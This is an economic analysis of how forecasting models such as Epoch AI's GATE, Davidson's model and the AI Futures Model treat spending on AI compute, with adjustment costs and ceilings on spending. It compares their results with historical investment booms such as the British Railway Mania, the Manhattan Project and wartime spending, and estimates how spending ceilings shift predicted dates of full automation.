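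5% + 1.45 × growth rate of consumption

When consumption grows at 2% a year, the required return is 7.9%. When it grows at 20%, the required return is 34%.

This preference for steady consumption is the model's main restraint on saving, but a fairly weak one. The world now saves about 27% of its output and consumes the other 73%. If the planner moved another 24% of output from consumption to AI, the last dollar given up would be worth 78% more to the household than a dollar is now. An investment that repays its cost many times over would still be well worth making.

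The 5% discount rate may even restrain investment too much. Epoch AI takes it from studies of the rates governments use to discount future consumption. Such rates usually allow for economic growth already, and the planner allows for it again through *η*. At 2% growth, a total rate of 5% would leave only about 2% for impatience, and a planner that patient would invest more in AI.

Early investment pays off late because the largest training run must grow roughly 200-fold from its starting size of 5 × 10^25 operations before the planner gets any new automation from it. AI starts to take over new tasks at about 10^30.5 effective operations, and full automation takes 10^36.5 by default. Running a model for longer can replace part of its training, up to a factor of about 300, and the 200-fold figure already allows for this.

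### What partial automation earns

Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI adds to output. GATE combines tasks using the same form of production function as Davidson's model, with *ρ* set to −0.65, which makes tasks complements. Ordinary capital receives 35% of output, and the other 65% goes to work, whether people or AI do it.

Suppose AI can do a fraction *f* of tasks, compute for those tasks is unlimited, and the stock of ordinary capital stays fixed. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − *f*)^(−1.65). If they can't move, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). The last column of the table gives AI's earnings as a share of output when each automated task gets ten times as much work as each remaining task.

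| Tasks automated | Maximum output, workers move (no automation = 1) | Maximum output, workers can't move | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 43% |

In GATE, AI's share of output approaches 65% at full automation, close to the 60% wage share from which Davidson derived his ceiling. But GATE calculates the share at every stage of automation, so AI's share is small while people still do most tasks.

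Potlogea and Ho (2025) found in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the remaining human tasks held back growth less than they had expected. In their default simulation, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of them. The table helps to explain this fast growth. Going from 10% to 30% automation raises the limit on output by about half, and if that happens in two or three years, output grows very fast even though the limit is modest.

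Diminishing returns limit spending on hardware research much more than spending on chips. The growth rate of hardware efficiency depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14. If spending rises tenfold, from the default of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, growth in operations per dollar rises only from 27.5% to 38%. Progress also slows as chips approach their physical limits. So the planner has much more reason to spend the next trillion dollars on chips than on designing better ones, unless buying chips quickly is expensive.

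### The cost of buying chips quickly

Buying chips quickly is very expensive in GATE. An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a capital stock fast rather than slowly. Let *I* be the value of the chips the planner wants in a year at their normal price, and *V* the value of the existing stock at that same price. The total bill is then

*V* ÷ (*χa*) × ((1 + *aI* ÷ *V*)^*χ* − 1)

The exponent *χ* determines how steeply costs rise. The timescale *a*, in years, determines how soon they start to matter.

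With an exponent of 2, the formula simplifies to

*I* + *aI*² ÷ (2*V*)

GATE uses this version for ordinary capital, with *a* = 1 year. A planner who wants to add as much capital in a year as already exists (*I* = *V*) pays 1.5 times its normal price, so a third of the total cost is adjustment cost. If the planner instead spends exactly *V*, it gets new capital worth 0.73*V* and loses the other 27% to adjustment costs. Epoch AI's documentation gives the loss in this example as about 70%, which seems to be the share of spending that becomes capital.

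For AI chips, the defaults are an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years. The table gives the total bill as a multiple of the normal price.

| Purchases in a year, relative to the existing stock | Ordinary capital (*χ* = 2, *a* = 1) | AI chips (*χ* = 4, *a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |

The extra cost applies to all purchases, including replacements. Since 30% of chips drop out of use each year, even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price.

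The two-year timescale has some support from a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent is a judgment. Economists usually assume an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI considers values from 3 to 5 plausible for chips because it reasons that they are harder to scale up.

Recent experience suggests that these costs are much too high. By Epoch AI's own estimate, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Tripling in a year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, and replacing retired chips adds 30%, so purchases ran at about 140% of the stock. The default formula implies that buyers paid about 18 times the normal price and that about 95% of their spending was a premium for speed. That's very hard to reconcile with 2025, when newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while the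 four companies' capital expenditure rose by 64%. One likely reason for the error is that manufacturers could still shift factory capacity from other products to AI chips.

Under the steep formula, higher expected returns also raise the spending share far more than the number of chips bought. A planner keeps buying until one more chip costs as much as it is worth. If another chip is worth 27 times its normal price, the planner buys chips equal to 100% of the stock and pays ten times the stock's value. If it is worth 1,000 times its normal price, purchases rise to 450% of the stock and the bill to about 1,250 times the stock's value.

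### A quarter of world output

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, its default settings immediately assigned 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. *GATE* calls this result unrealistic. Investment in the supply of compute alone could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of output.

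| AI investment | $ trillion | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default, as released | nearly 20 | 20% |
| GATE, default, June 2025 | 25 | 24% |
| GATE, research wedge and uncertain investors | about 16.5 | 15% |
| Four companies' capex, 2025 | 0.41 | 0.35% |
| Four companies' capex, 2026 forecast | 0.73 | 0.57% |

The last two rows include spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies, but correcting for this could not close such a large gap.

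The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. Suppose full automation is ten years away, and reaching it one year sooner adds one year's wage bill to output. If wages are still $50 trillion and the required return is 7.9%, the extra year is worth about $23 trillion today. If the economy grows at 20% a year until then, the wage bill reaches $370 trillion, but the required return rises to 34% and the extra year is worth about $12 trillion today. The lower figure is still 30 times the four companies' capital expenditure in 2025.

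Spending can also jump in the first year because the adjustment cost depends on the size of purchases relative to the stock, not on how much purchases change from the year before. Epoch AI sets actual compute investment at the start to $200 billion, but the planner can change that level immediately. Epoch AI explains that the computer searches for the best possible plan, so the early years can look quite different from the present. A penalty for changing investment from one year to the next would spread the jump over several years.

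The default stock of ordinary capital is $450 trillion and loses 6.5% of its value a year, so maintaining it costs about $29 trillion a year, roughly what the world now saves. To invest another $25 trillion in AI, the planner has to cut consumption or let houses, roads and factories run down. In the published simulations, much of the money comes from ordinary capital.

Most of that money goes to adjustment costs rather than chips. The default stock of compute for running AI is 10^28 operations a year, and a dollar buys hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year, so the stock would cost about $10 billion to replace. If the adjustment cost depends on that stock and the planner spends the whole $25 trillion on hardware, it buys chips that would normally cost about $54 billion, and the stock grows sixfold. Epoch AI derived the 10^28 by cutting higher estimates, one of which was 3 × 10^29.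 With that higher estimate, the initial stock is worth $300 billion, $25 trillion buys chips worth about $610 billion, and the stock grows 2.7-fold. The world's actual stock tripled that year for a small fraction of $25 trillion.

The 24% in GATE is therefore not comparable with Davidson's ceiling of 10%. Davidson holds chip prices constant, so 10% of the $110 trillion economy in GATE would buy $11 trillion worth of chips at normal prices. That is at least 18 times as many chips as GATE's planner gets for more than twice the money. A modeler who copied the 24% into a model with constant chip prices would greatly overstate how much compute that share of output buys.

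### Why actual investors spend so much less

Potlogea and Ho say they aren't entirely sure why GATE's investment exceeds actual spending by so much. One explanation is that companies capture only part of the value of their research, since competitors learn from it. GATE has an optional setting for this, the research wedge *ξ*, which makes the planner underrate the returns to research. Setting *ξ* to 10 barely changes investment in 2025.

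This evidence against the explanation is weaker than it seems. In the main description of the wedge, the planner counts only a tenth of research spending, but growth in efficiency depends on that spending to the power 0.14, so the growth the planner expects falls by just 28%. *GATE* also describes the wedge inconsistently. Its formula for the marginal return lacks a factor of 1 ÷ *ξ* and, taken literally, would raise the return, while an appendix describes a planner who underrates the returns by the full factor of *ξ*. In every version, the wedge leaves the returns to buying chips unchanged, and a company that builds a data center may also capture only a small part of what its customers gain.

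Uncertainty about automation makes more difference. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate everything. Together with the wedge, this cut first-year investment from 24% of output to about 15%. Investment may not have fallen further partly because automating 30% of tasks can still raise output by up to 80%. A planner who feared that automation would stop at 10% would have much less reason to invest. The uncertainty setting can also only delay investment, because full automation always turns out to be possible in GATE if the planner gives it any chance.

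Their other candidate explanations are harder to model. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. GATE lets software replace workers in every task, but physical work needs robots, and nobody knows what automating it would cost. Investors may also dislike risks they can't measure, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. The model could also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

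Potlogea and Ho still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they consider the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The forecast also astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. It looks even less likely now that the IMF expects real growth of 3.1% in 2026. The growth forecast and the investment result come from the same simulation, so doubts about one apply to the other.

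The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that private investors in complete, competitive markets would arrive at the planner's plan, apart from research spillovers, so assuming a planner isn't unrealistic in itself. He recommends adding taxes, subsidies and other wedges on investment, which economists can do easily. These wouldn't all reduce spending, since companies that expect one winner to take most of the market may invest more than is good for society, and AI's risks make it less obvious that research is underfunded. Golub also calls some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and objects to keeping *ρ* fixed, since the ways people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves.

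In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a second reviewer criticized the model from the opposite direction, arguing that it effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people. He couldn't tell whether AI in the model could speed up the construction of chip factories, and the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skipped some sections, so he may have missed relevant settings. But his point about factories applies to the formula above, because both *χ* and *a* stay constant during a simulation, even when AI can do every job involved in building a factory.

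GATE's unrealistically high investment more likely comes from the expected returns, or from how confidently the planner acts on them, than from low adjustment costs, which already appear to be far too high. Real investors have to borrow against revenue that may never arrive or may go to competitors. The planner counts every gain to every household for many decades, and by default is certain that full automation will come.

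### A compute path set in advance

The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group behind AI 2027 released in December 2025, has users enter the future growth of compute instead of using a planner. The model calculates what AI developers can achieve with that compute. It extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute would be enough for an automated coder, meaning AI that can do all the programming at a leading developer. It then calculates how much partly automated programming speeds up research, using the same kind of production function as GATE.

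Feedback in this model works through algorithms. Faster research makes each chip more useful but doesn't lead anyone to buy more chips, so limits on spending can enter only through the compute path, as slower growth in later years.

The division of a company's compute among experiments, training and running AI programmers is also an assumption. Replacing it with the best possible division is difficult because the result would depend on an arbitrary deadline. A company that wanted the most capable model by the end of the year would use all its chips for experiments until some date, then switch them all to training, which would be an odd way to run a company. But a fixed division is also unrealistic, because a real company would move a chip from experiments to running AI programmers if it would do more for research there.

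If prices per chip are constant and growth is steady, the spending needed for a given compute path grows at the growth rate of compute minus the growth rate of operations per dollar. In AI 2027's earlier forecast, world compute grows 2.25-fold a year, a continuous rate of 81%. Subtracting GATE's 27.5% for better hardware leaves spending growth of about 54%. If world output grows at 5% in current dollars, the share spent on compute would rise from 0.57% in 2026 to 10% in about six years, though the forecast ends long before then. In the Europe 2031 forecast, growth in world compute falls to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, or 22%. This is slower than the assumed improvement in hardware, so spending on chips would be shrinking by about 5% a year.

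### What takes the ceiling's place

| Model | How spending changes | What the modeler must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Grows at a set rate up to a set share of output | The ceiling, the growth rates and the date of wake-up |
| GATE | A planner compares costs with returns | The compute needed for automation, returns to research, adjustment costs, and investors' patience and beliefs |
| AI Futures Model | Follows a path entered in advance | Growth of compute in every year and its division among uses |

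GATE replaces the guess at a fixed ceiling with several less visible guesses. Epoch AI finds that the most important are the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. The first could be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. A reader can judge fairly easily whether 10% of world output is too much to spend on compute, but not whether 10^36.5 operations would be enough to automate all work. GATE's advantage is that its spending responds to changes that would not affect a fixed ceiling. For example, the planner spends less if AI turns out to be less useful than expected.

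A modeler could combine the two approaches by giving GATE's planner a maximum share. Davidson's 10% ceiling rarely binds in his simulations, but GATE's planner, which has no ceiling, invests 24% of output in the first year, or 15% with the wedge and uncertain investors. These figures include research spending, but if most of the money goes to chips, a 10% ceiling would determine the planner's compute spending from the start.

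## What past investment shares say about the ceilings

Investment in British railways peaked at 7.3% of national output in 1847, the highest peacetime share for a new technology among the cases below. Governments have spent up to about 40% of national output in wartime. Davidson's 10% ceiling applies to world output, so these national shares support a lower ceiling than their size suggests.

### Peak spending in seven cases

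The usual precedents for spending on a single goal are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts spending on each at 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. Apollo's share depends on what counts as part of the program. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion budget in 1966, its peak year, so counting the whole agency raises the share to about 0.6%. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* includes facilities and the tracking network and puts the total cost at $25.8 billion, a third more than NASA's own total of $19.4 billion. Raising the peak-year share by a third gives about 0.5%.

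The British Railway Mania of the 1840s is much better documented than most investment booms. Odlyzko (2010) compiles economic historians' annual estimates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Railway investment rose from 1.0% of GDP in 1844 to 7.3% in 1847 and averaged 5.0% from 1845 to 1849. Almost all the money came from private individuals.

The evidence on American railroads is weaker. Tunguz (2025), in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) both report that railroad investment peaked at 6% of US GDP, but Tunguz is a venture investor and Advisor Perspectives relies on Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst. A chart of past booms from the asset manager Vanguard shows railroad investment rising by about 1.3 percentage points over five years. The 6% peak and the 1.3-point rise could both be right if railroads already took almost 5% of output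 before the boom, or if the figures describe different booms.

Kedrosky estimates investment in the telecom boom around 2000 at 1% of US GDP. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, gives 1.2%, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give about 1.5%. Using a broader definition of investment changes the figure much more than choosing among these estimates. According to Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, all US investment in information technology, including software, reached 5% of GDP in 2025, passing its peak from 2000.

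Electrification is the hardest case to measure, because utilities, factories and households all paid for parts of it over several decades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, includes the electrification boom of the late 1920s among its precedents for AI, but the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* doesn't give the boom's share of output.

The Manhattan Project's budget gives a rough estimate of US wartime spending. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending, which implies that federal spending was about 40% of GDP. Because the two project figures are rounded, anything from 33% to 47% is consistent with them. The Congressional Research Service dates the project's peak to 1946, but federal spending of 40% of GDP fits the war years better. Some federal spending was civilian, so the military share was a little lower.

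| Case | Peak annual spending | Whose output | Years from low to peak | Who paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | United States | 3–4 | Federal government | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo program | 0.4–0.6% | United States | 6 | Federal government | Congressional Research Service, Dreier |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | United Kingdom | 3 | Private individuals | Odlyzko |
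| US railroads, 19th century | up to 6% | United States | about 5 | Private investors, with government help | Tunguz, Vanguard |
| Electrification, late 1920s | – | – | – | Utilities, factories and households | BIS |
| Telecom, 2000 | 1–1.5% | United States | 5–6 | Companies, with investors' money | Slok, Wachter and Wachter, Vanguard |
| Second World War | about 40% | United States | about 4 | Federal government, from taxes and loans | Derived from Congressional Research Service |

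Other booms have reached 5–7% of national output. US housing investment peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, according to Slok. Aldasoro and colleagues find that investment rose by more than 5% of GDP in both the Japanese commercial property boom of 1984 to 1991 and the Australian mining boom of 2005 to 2012. These cases show that a rich country can shift that much of its output into one kind of asset within about seven years, although none of them was a bet on a new technology.

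The British case also shows how fast an investment share can rise. The railways' share grew at a continuous rate of 67% a year from 1844 to 1847, faster than the 50% a year at which the AI share is growing in 2026. Its largest rise in a single year was 2.7 percentage points, in 1846. If the AI share grows at Davidson's 19%, it rises by 1.7 points in the last year before it reaches 10%, which is less than the British maximum. At 53%, the rate implied by this year's capital spending plans, it would rise by 4.1 points, which is more than the British maximum and would be a share of world output rather than one country's.

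### Converting national shares to world shares

Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reports a forecast that world spending on AI and data centers will be $800 billion in 2026, or 0.6% of GWP. A ceiling of 10% of GWP therefore leaves room for sixteenfold growth. The same forecast puts U.S. spending at about 2% of U.S. GDP, but comparing that share with the ceiling would suggest room for only fivefold growth, because the ceiling applies to world output.

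The historical peaks also need to be converted to shares of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an American boom that took 6% of US GDP would cost about $2 trillion today, or 1.5% of world output. For the world share to reach 6%, every other country would have to invest the same share of its GDP at the same time. To pay for all of Davidson's 10% alone, the United States would have to spend 39% of its GDP, about the same share as the federal government spent at the height of the Second World War.

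National shares can also overstate the sacrifice behind today's spending, because the largest technology companies earn revenue and borrow worldwide. Their spending could therefore exceed the historical peaks as a share of US GDP without Americans giving up as much as British investors did in the 1840s.

### What 10% of world output would displace

The world invests about 27% of its output, in everything from houses to power stations. Davidson's ceiling equals more than a third of that investment, or a fifth to a sixth of what workers earn.

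Spending on energy can be estimated roughly from oil. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day. BIS reports that this year's conflict in the Middle East raised the price of crude by 67% to a peak of $120 a barrel, so it was about $72 beforehand. At that price, a year's oil costs $2.6 trillion, or 2% of GWP. If crude oil makes up a quarter to a third of the world's energy bill, that bill is 6–8% of GWP. Compute spending at Davidson's ceiling would then exceed all spending on energy.

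Raising compute spending from 0.6% to 10% of GWP would divert 9.4% of GWP from consumption or other investment. If it all came from consumption, including government services, consumption would fall from 73% to 63.6% of GWP, or by about an eighth. If it all came from other investment, that investment would fall from 26.4% to 17% of GWP, or by more than a third.

Whether people would feel poorer depends on how quickly the share rises. The table compares a rise over 15 years, as in Davidson's model, with one over five years, assuming that world output grows by 3% a year.

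| Where the money comes from | Growth of that spending if the rise takes 15 years | Growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| Other investment | 0.1% a year | −5.8% a year |

Over 15 years, consumption could still grow by more than a third. Over five years, it would barely grow, and consumption per person would fall as the population grew. If the money for a five-year rise came out of other investment instead, the world would build far fewer houses and factories each year, and perhaps fewer of the power stations that data centers need. Faster economic growth from AI would ease all of this if it came early enough.

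The British figures show which of these happened in the 1840s.

| Year | Railway investment, share of GDP | Other investment, share of GDP | All investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 1845 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 1846 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| 1847 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| 1848 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| 1849 | 4.2% | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| 1850 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |

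Other investment grew alongside railway investment. Total investment rose by almost 9% of GDP in three years, and all other spending shrank as a share of output. However, Britain was coming out of a long depression, so part of the increase probably came from idle workers and savings. An economy with fewer idle resources would have to cut other spending more to raise investment by the same amount.

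### Which precedents support which ceilings

The single projects are the natural comparison for Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP on one training run, but they peaked at only 0.4–0.6%. The closest match is the London and Birmingham Railway, one of Britain's first main lines. It cost about £5 million in the 1830s, or 1% of a year's GDP, according to Odlyzko, and private investors paid for all of it. The federal government paid for the Panama Canal, which also cost about 1% of a year's US GDP, but both projects took years to build.

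Large companies can now match the budgets of government projects such as the Manhattan Project. In 2026, 0.4% of US GDP is $131 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each plan to spend well over that on capital expenditure this year, and Meta plans to spend slightly more. Their money is spread across many data centers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Still, budgets of this size make Cotra's ceiling look reasonable for a training run that investors expect to be very profitable.

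Past infrastructure booms support a ceiling of a few percent. The telecom boom reached 1–1.5% of national output, and railways and property reached 5–7%. If countries that produce half the world's output all reached 6% at once, and the rest spent almost nothing, the world share would be 3%. Reaching a ceiling of 5% of GWP would require every country to invest at roughly the Railway Mania's five-year average rate at the same time.

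Wars provide the only historical examples of spending 10% or more of output. Besides the American case, Britain spent £107 million in 1814 to fight Napoleon, about 36% of its GDP of roughly £300 million. Davidson derives his 10% ceiling from the wages that AI might replace, not from wartime spending. No peacetime example comes near 10% of world output, so his ceiling has to rest on that argument or a better one.

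### Why the booms ended

A historical peak is a ceiling only if something prevented spending from going higher. In most of these cases, spending instead fell because investors were disappointed or because the project had achieved its goal.

Railway promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn about £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, finds that costs were typically 50–100% higher than promised and that revenue on the new lines was mostly £1,000–1,500 a mile. Yearly revenue, before running costs, was therefore about 2.5–5% of construction costs instead of the promised 10%. Share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Britain also had a financial panic and a recession in 1847, so poor returns weren't the only problem. But investment would probably have lasted longer if the new lines had earned what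 promoters had promised.

Railway construction spending peaked two years after share prices did. Investors paid a small deposit for each share, perhaps £1 out of £20, and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Companies also preferred to finish half-built lines and earn something rather than abandon them. Spending in 1847 therefore reflected decisions investors made in 1845 and 1846. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments could similarly keep AI spending high for a while after investors lose confidence.

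Railway investment had already risen to about 2% of British GDP in an earlier boom, in 1838 and 1839, then fallen by half. Within a decade it reached three and a half times that 2%, so the earlier peak was a poor guide to the limit. The earlier boom may have helped to cause the later one. It eventually paid its investors well, as Odlyzko (2010) describes in *This time is different*, and investors in the 1840s knew this.

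The government projects stopped growing for other reasons. Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the first Moon landing, once NASA had paid for much of the development. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million, and congressional leaders in effect set no limit on its budget. Its 0.4% share of GDP therefore indicates how much money building the bomb required. The country could have paid more, since the rest of federal spending was a hundred times as large.

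The telecom boom ended much as the railway boom had. BIS says that canals, railways, electrification and the internet all involved real technological breakthroughs and drew in more capital than their commercial returns could justify. Each boom ended in a recession. Lenders and shareholders who remember this may pull back from AI sooner, which would lower the peak share. But competition may raise it. *The AI investment race* (2026) models companies racing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 50% more than would be best for society. It also finds that larger booms end in worse busts, so a high share reached this way might not last.

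### What wartime shares show

Governments reached 36–40% of output through taxes, borrowing and compulsion. In 1814 Britain borrowed about a third of what it spent. In the Second World War, the United States also rationed food and fuel, conscripted soldiers and told manufacturers what to make. Shareholders can't do any of this, and they can sell their shares if the spending looks unwise.

Wartime spending also drew on almost every industry, because it paid for ships, food, uniforms and wages. AI compute depends on a narrow supply chain, so a government that can spend 40% of output on a war can't necessarily spend 10% on this one kind of product.

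Supporters of the Railway Mania made the same comparison with war spending. They asked why Britain, which had spent over £100 million a year fighting Napoleon when it was poorer, couldn't spend as much on a useful transport network. They were right that Britain could raise a great deal of money, since railway investment reached £44 million a year, but that didn't make the railways profitable.

Wartime shares are more relevant if governments come to see AI as essential to national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that both the Manhattan Project and Apollo were responses to a perceived threat from a rival power. A threat could therefore persuade a government to pay for compute that private investors wouldn't fund. But spending on each of these programs was around half a percent of GDP, not counting the general war effort.

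### Two ways in which AI differs

Railways and telephone networks made workers more productive, but people still did most of the work. AI could replace workers, which would affect the ceiling by changing how quickly returns on investment fall. Once Britain had connected its main cities by rail, each extra line carried less traffic. AI that could do any cognitive task would have no obvious saturation point, because its owners could move it from one kind of work to another. BIS adds that AI might produce new ideas itself, which would remove a basic limit on economic growth.

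But BIS also describes how automation could reduce investment. Workers spend most of their income, so if AI takes over their jobs and the income goes to people who save more, demand falls. Companies then have less reason to automate the next task. In the BIS model of this "demand bottleneck", growth rises at first and later falls below its historical trend. This would limit spending on compute even if AI were capable of doing more. The effect depends on where the profits go, and governments could weaken it by taxing the owners and supporting people who had lost their jobs.

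The second difference is that chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that data centers need frequent new hardware, whereas railways could last a century. British investors could stop building in 1850 and still have the lines, but AI investors' computing capacity would soon shrink if they stopped buying chips.

Rapid depreciation makes a high AI share harder to sustain, but it also makes the result less extraordinary than it seems. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, spending a steady 10% of GWP on them, which is Davidson's ceiling, maintains a stock worth only about 30% of a year's output. That stock would be smaller relative to the world economy than railways were relative to Britain's in 1850, when cumulative investment in them equaled 46% of a year's GDP.

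### The case for a low ceiling and the case for a high one

One argument for a low ceiling, of perhaps 1–3% of GWP, is that investors have never devoted more than that to a single new technology worldwide, as far as the record shows. Even in the most extreme national boom, investment stayed above 5% of GDP for only three years. Financial analysts don't expect AI investment to exceed these levels soon. Slok reports a consensus that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure will stay at about 3% of US GDP from 2027 to 2029, which is less than 0.8% of GWP. Analysts may well be too cautious, and Vanguard found that AI investment was rising faster than it had predicted in December 2025. But further growth depends on lenders who have seen earlier booms collapse.

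The argument for a ceiling of 10% or more starts from the fact that the world now invests a much larger share of its output than Britain did in 1847. Railways made up half of all British investment that year, and half of today's world investment would be 13.5% of GWP. People are also far richer and spend less of their income on food, so they could postpone more consumption. Odlyzko makes a similar point by comparing railway spending with taxes, which may reflect how much income people could spare. By that measure, peak railway spending was equivalent to $3.7 trillion a year in the United States in 2009, more than three times the figure he gets from GDP.

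This argument is weaker for the world as a whole. Many countries have no large AI companies, and people there would have to send much of their savings abroad. Investment also includes housing, roads and the replacement of worn-out equipment, which people can't postpone for long. So spending half of all investment on AI compute is more plausible for one country during a short boom than for the world over many years.

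The better argument for a high ceiling is that AI might earn enough to justify the spending. Wachter and Wachter try to infer companies' expectations from how much they invest, assuming that the investments at least break even. In their scenarios, AI would make up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030, depending on how often further breakthroughs occur. At the upper end, investing 10% of the economy's output would mean reinvesting about a quarter of what the AI sector produces, which is high but not absurd.

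This method's weakness is that it assumes companies are right on average. Applied to Britain in 1847, it would have implied that railways were about to become very profitable, shortly before many railway shareholders were ruined. The companies' spending is better evidence of how much investors will risk before AI has earned much. Whether they would eventually spend 10% of world output depends mainly on whether the income arrives before they lose patience.

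## How much the ceiling and the growth rate change the predicted dates

At the growth rates in Cotra's report, lowering a spending ceiling tenfold delays full automation by at most about four years. The delay is shorter if spending reaches the lower ceiling late or if AI is already speeding up research by then, and there is no delay if spending never reaches it. In Davidson's model, spending seldom reaches the ceiling of 10% of gross world product, so the ceiling has little effect on his median dates. It matters more in scenarios where automation comes late.

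### The delay from a lower ceiling

Take two forecasts that differ only in their ceilings, *X* and a higher one, *Y*. Spending follows the same path in both until it reaches *X*. In the first forecast it then grows only as fast as the world economy, while in the second it keeps its earlier pace until it reaches *Y*. From then on, the second forecast always has *Y* ÷ *X* times as much effective compute as the first. If hardware and algorithms improve equally fast in both, the first reaches any given amount later by

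ln(*Y* ÷ *X*) ÷ *g* years

where *g* is the continuous growth rate of effective compute once spending has reached its ceiling.

In Cotra's central projection, effective compute grows at 84% a year before the ceiling and 59% after it. A ceiling half as high therefore delays the predicted dates by 1.2 years, one a third as high by 1.9 years, and one a tenth as high by 3.9 years.

These are maximums. The share of output spent on compute grows at 25% a year, the difference between the two rates, so spending takes 9.2 years to climb from one ceiling to another ten times as high. Effective compute grows by 3.4 orders of magnitude in that time. If full automation takes less than that, it arrives before spending reaches the higher ceiling, and the delay is only

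*D* ÷ *g* − *D* ÷ (*g* + *s*)

Here *s* is the share growth rate, and *D* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute still has to grow when spending reaches the lower ceiling. One more order of magnitude of effective compute takes 3.9 years with spending at the ceiling and 2.7 years without a ceiling, a delay of 1.2 years.

| Growth in effective compute still to come | Delay if the ceiling is half as high | A third as high | A tenth as high |
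|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delays. Astral Codex Ten's figure for algorithmic progress is 200% a year, which is 110% in continuous terms. If this replaces Cotra's 28%, effective compute grows at 141% a year after spending reaches the ceiling, and a ceiling one-tenth as high delays the predicted date by at most 1.6 years.

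### Which limit sets the date

The predicted date depends on both the ceiling on spending and how fast spending grows. The next table assumes that compute spending starts at 0.6% of world output and that full automation takes 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. It also assumes that hardware and algorithms each improve at 28% a year, world output grows at 3% a year, and the largest run always uses the same fraction of the world's chips. The columns show results for Davidson's low, central and high growth rates for spending.

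| Ceiling, share of GWP | Years to full automation if spending grows at 10% | At 22% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 3% | 14.0 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

With a ceiling of 1%, the growth rate doesn't affect the predicted date, because spending has reached 1% of output by the time full automation arrives in all three cases. Raising the ceiling above 3% has no effect when spending growth is 10%, because spending never gets that high.

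The predictions in the table span about five years. The amount of compute needed for full automation can easily matter more, and forecasters know it much less well than the ceiling or the growth rate. If full automation takes three orders of magnitude more compute instead of four, the central case (22% growth and a 10% ceiling) falls from 11.8 years to 8.9. If it takes five, the central case rises to 14.8 years.

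With the same starting point and central growth rate, compute spending reaches 1.3% of world output in 2030, 3.3% in 2035 and 8.6% in 2040. Someone who expects full automation by 2035 can therefore ignore the difference between a 10% ceiling and a 30% ceiling, but a 1% ceiling would affect their forecast.

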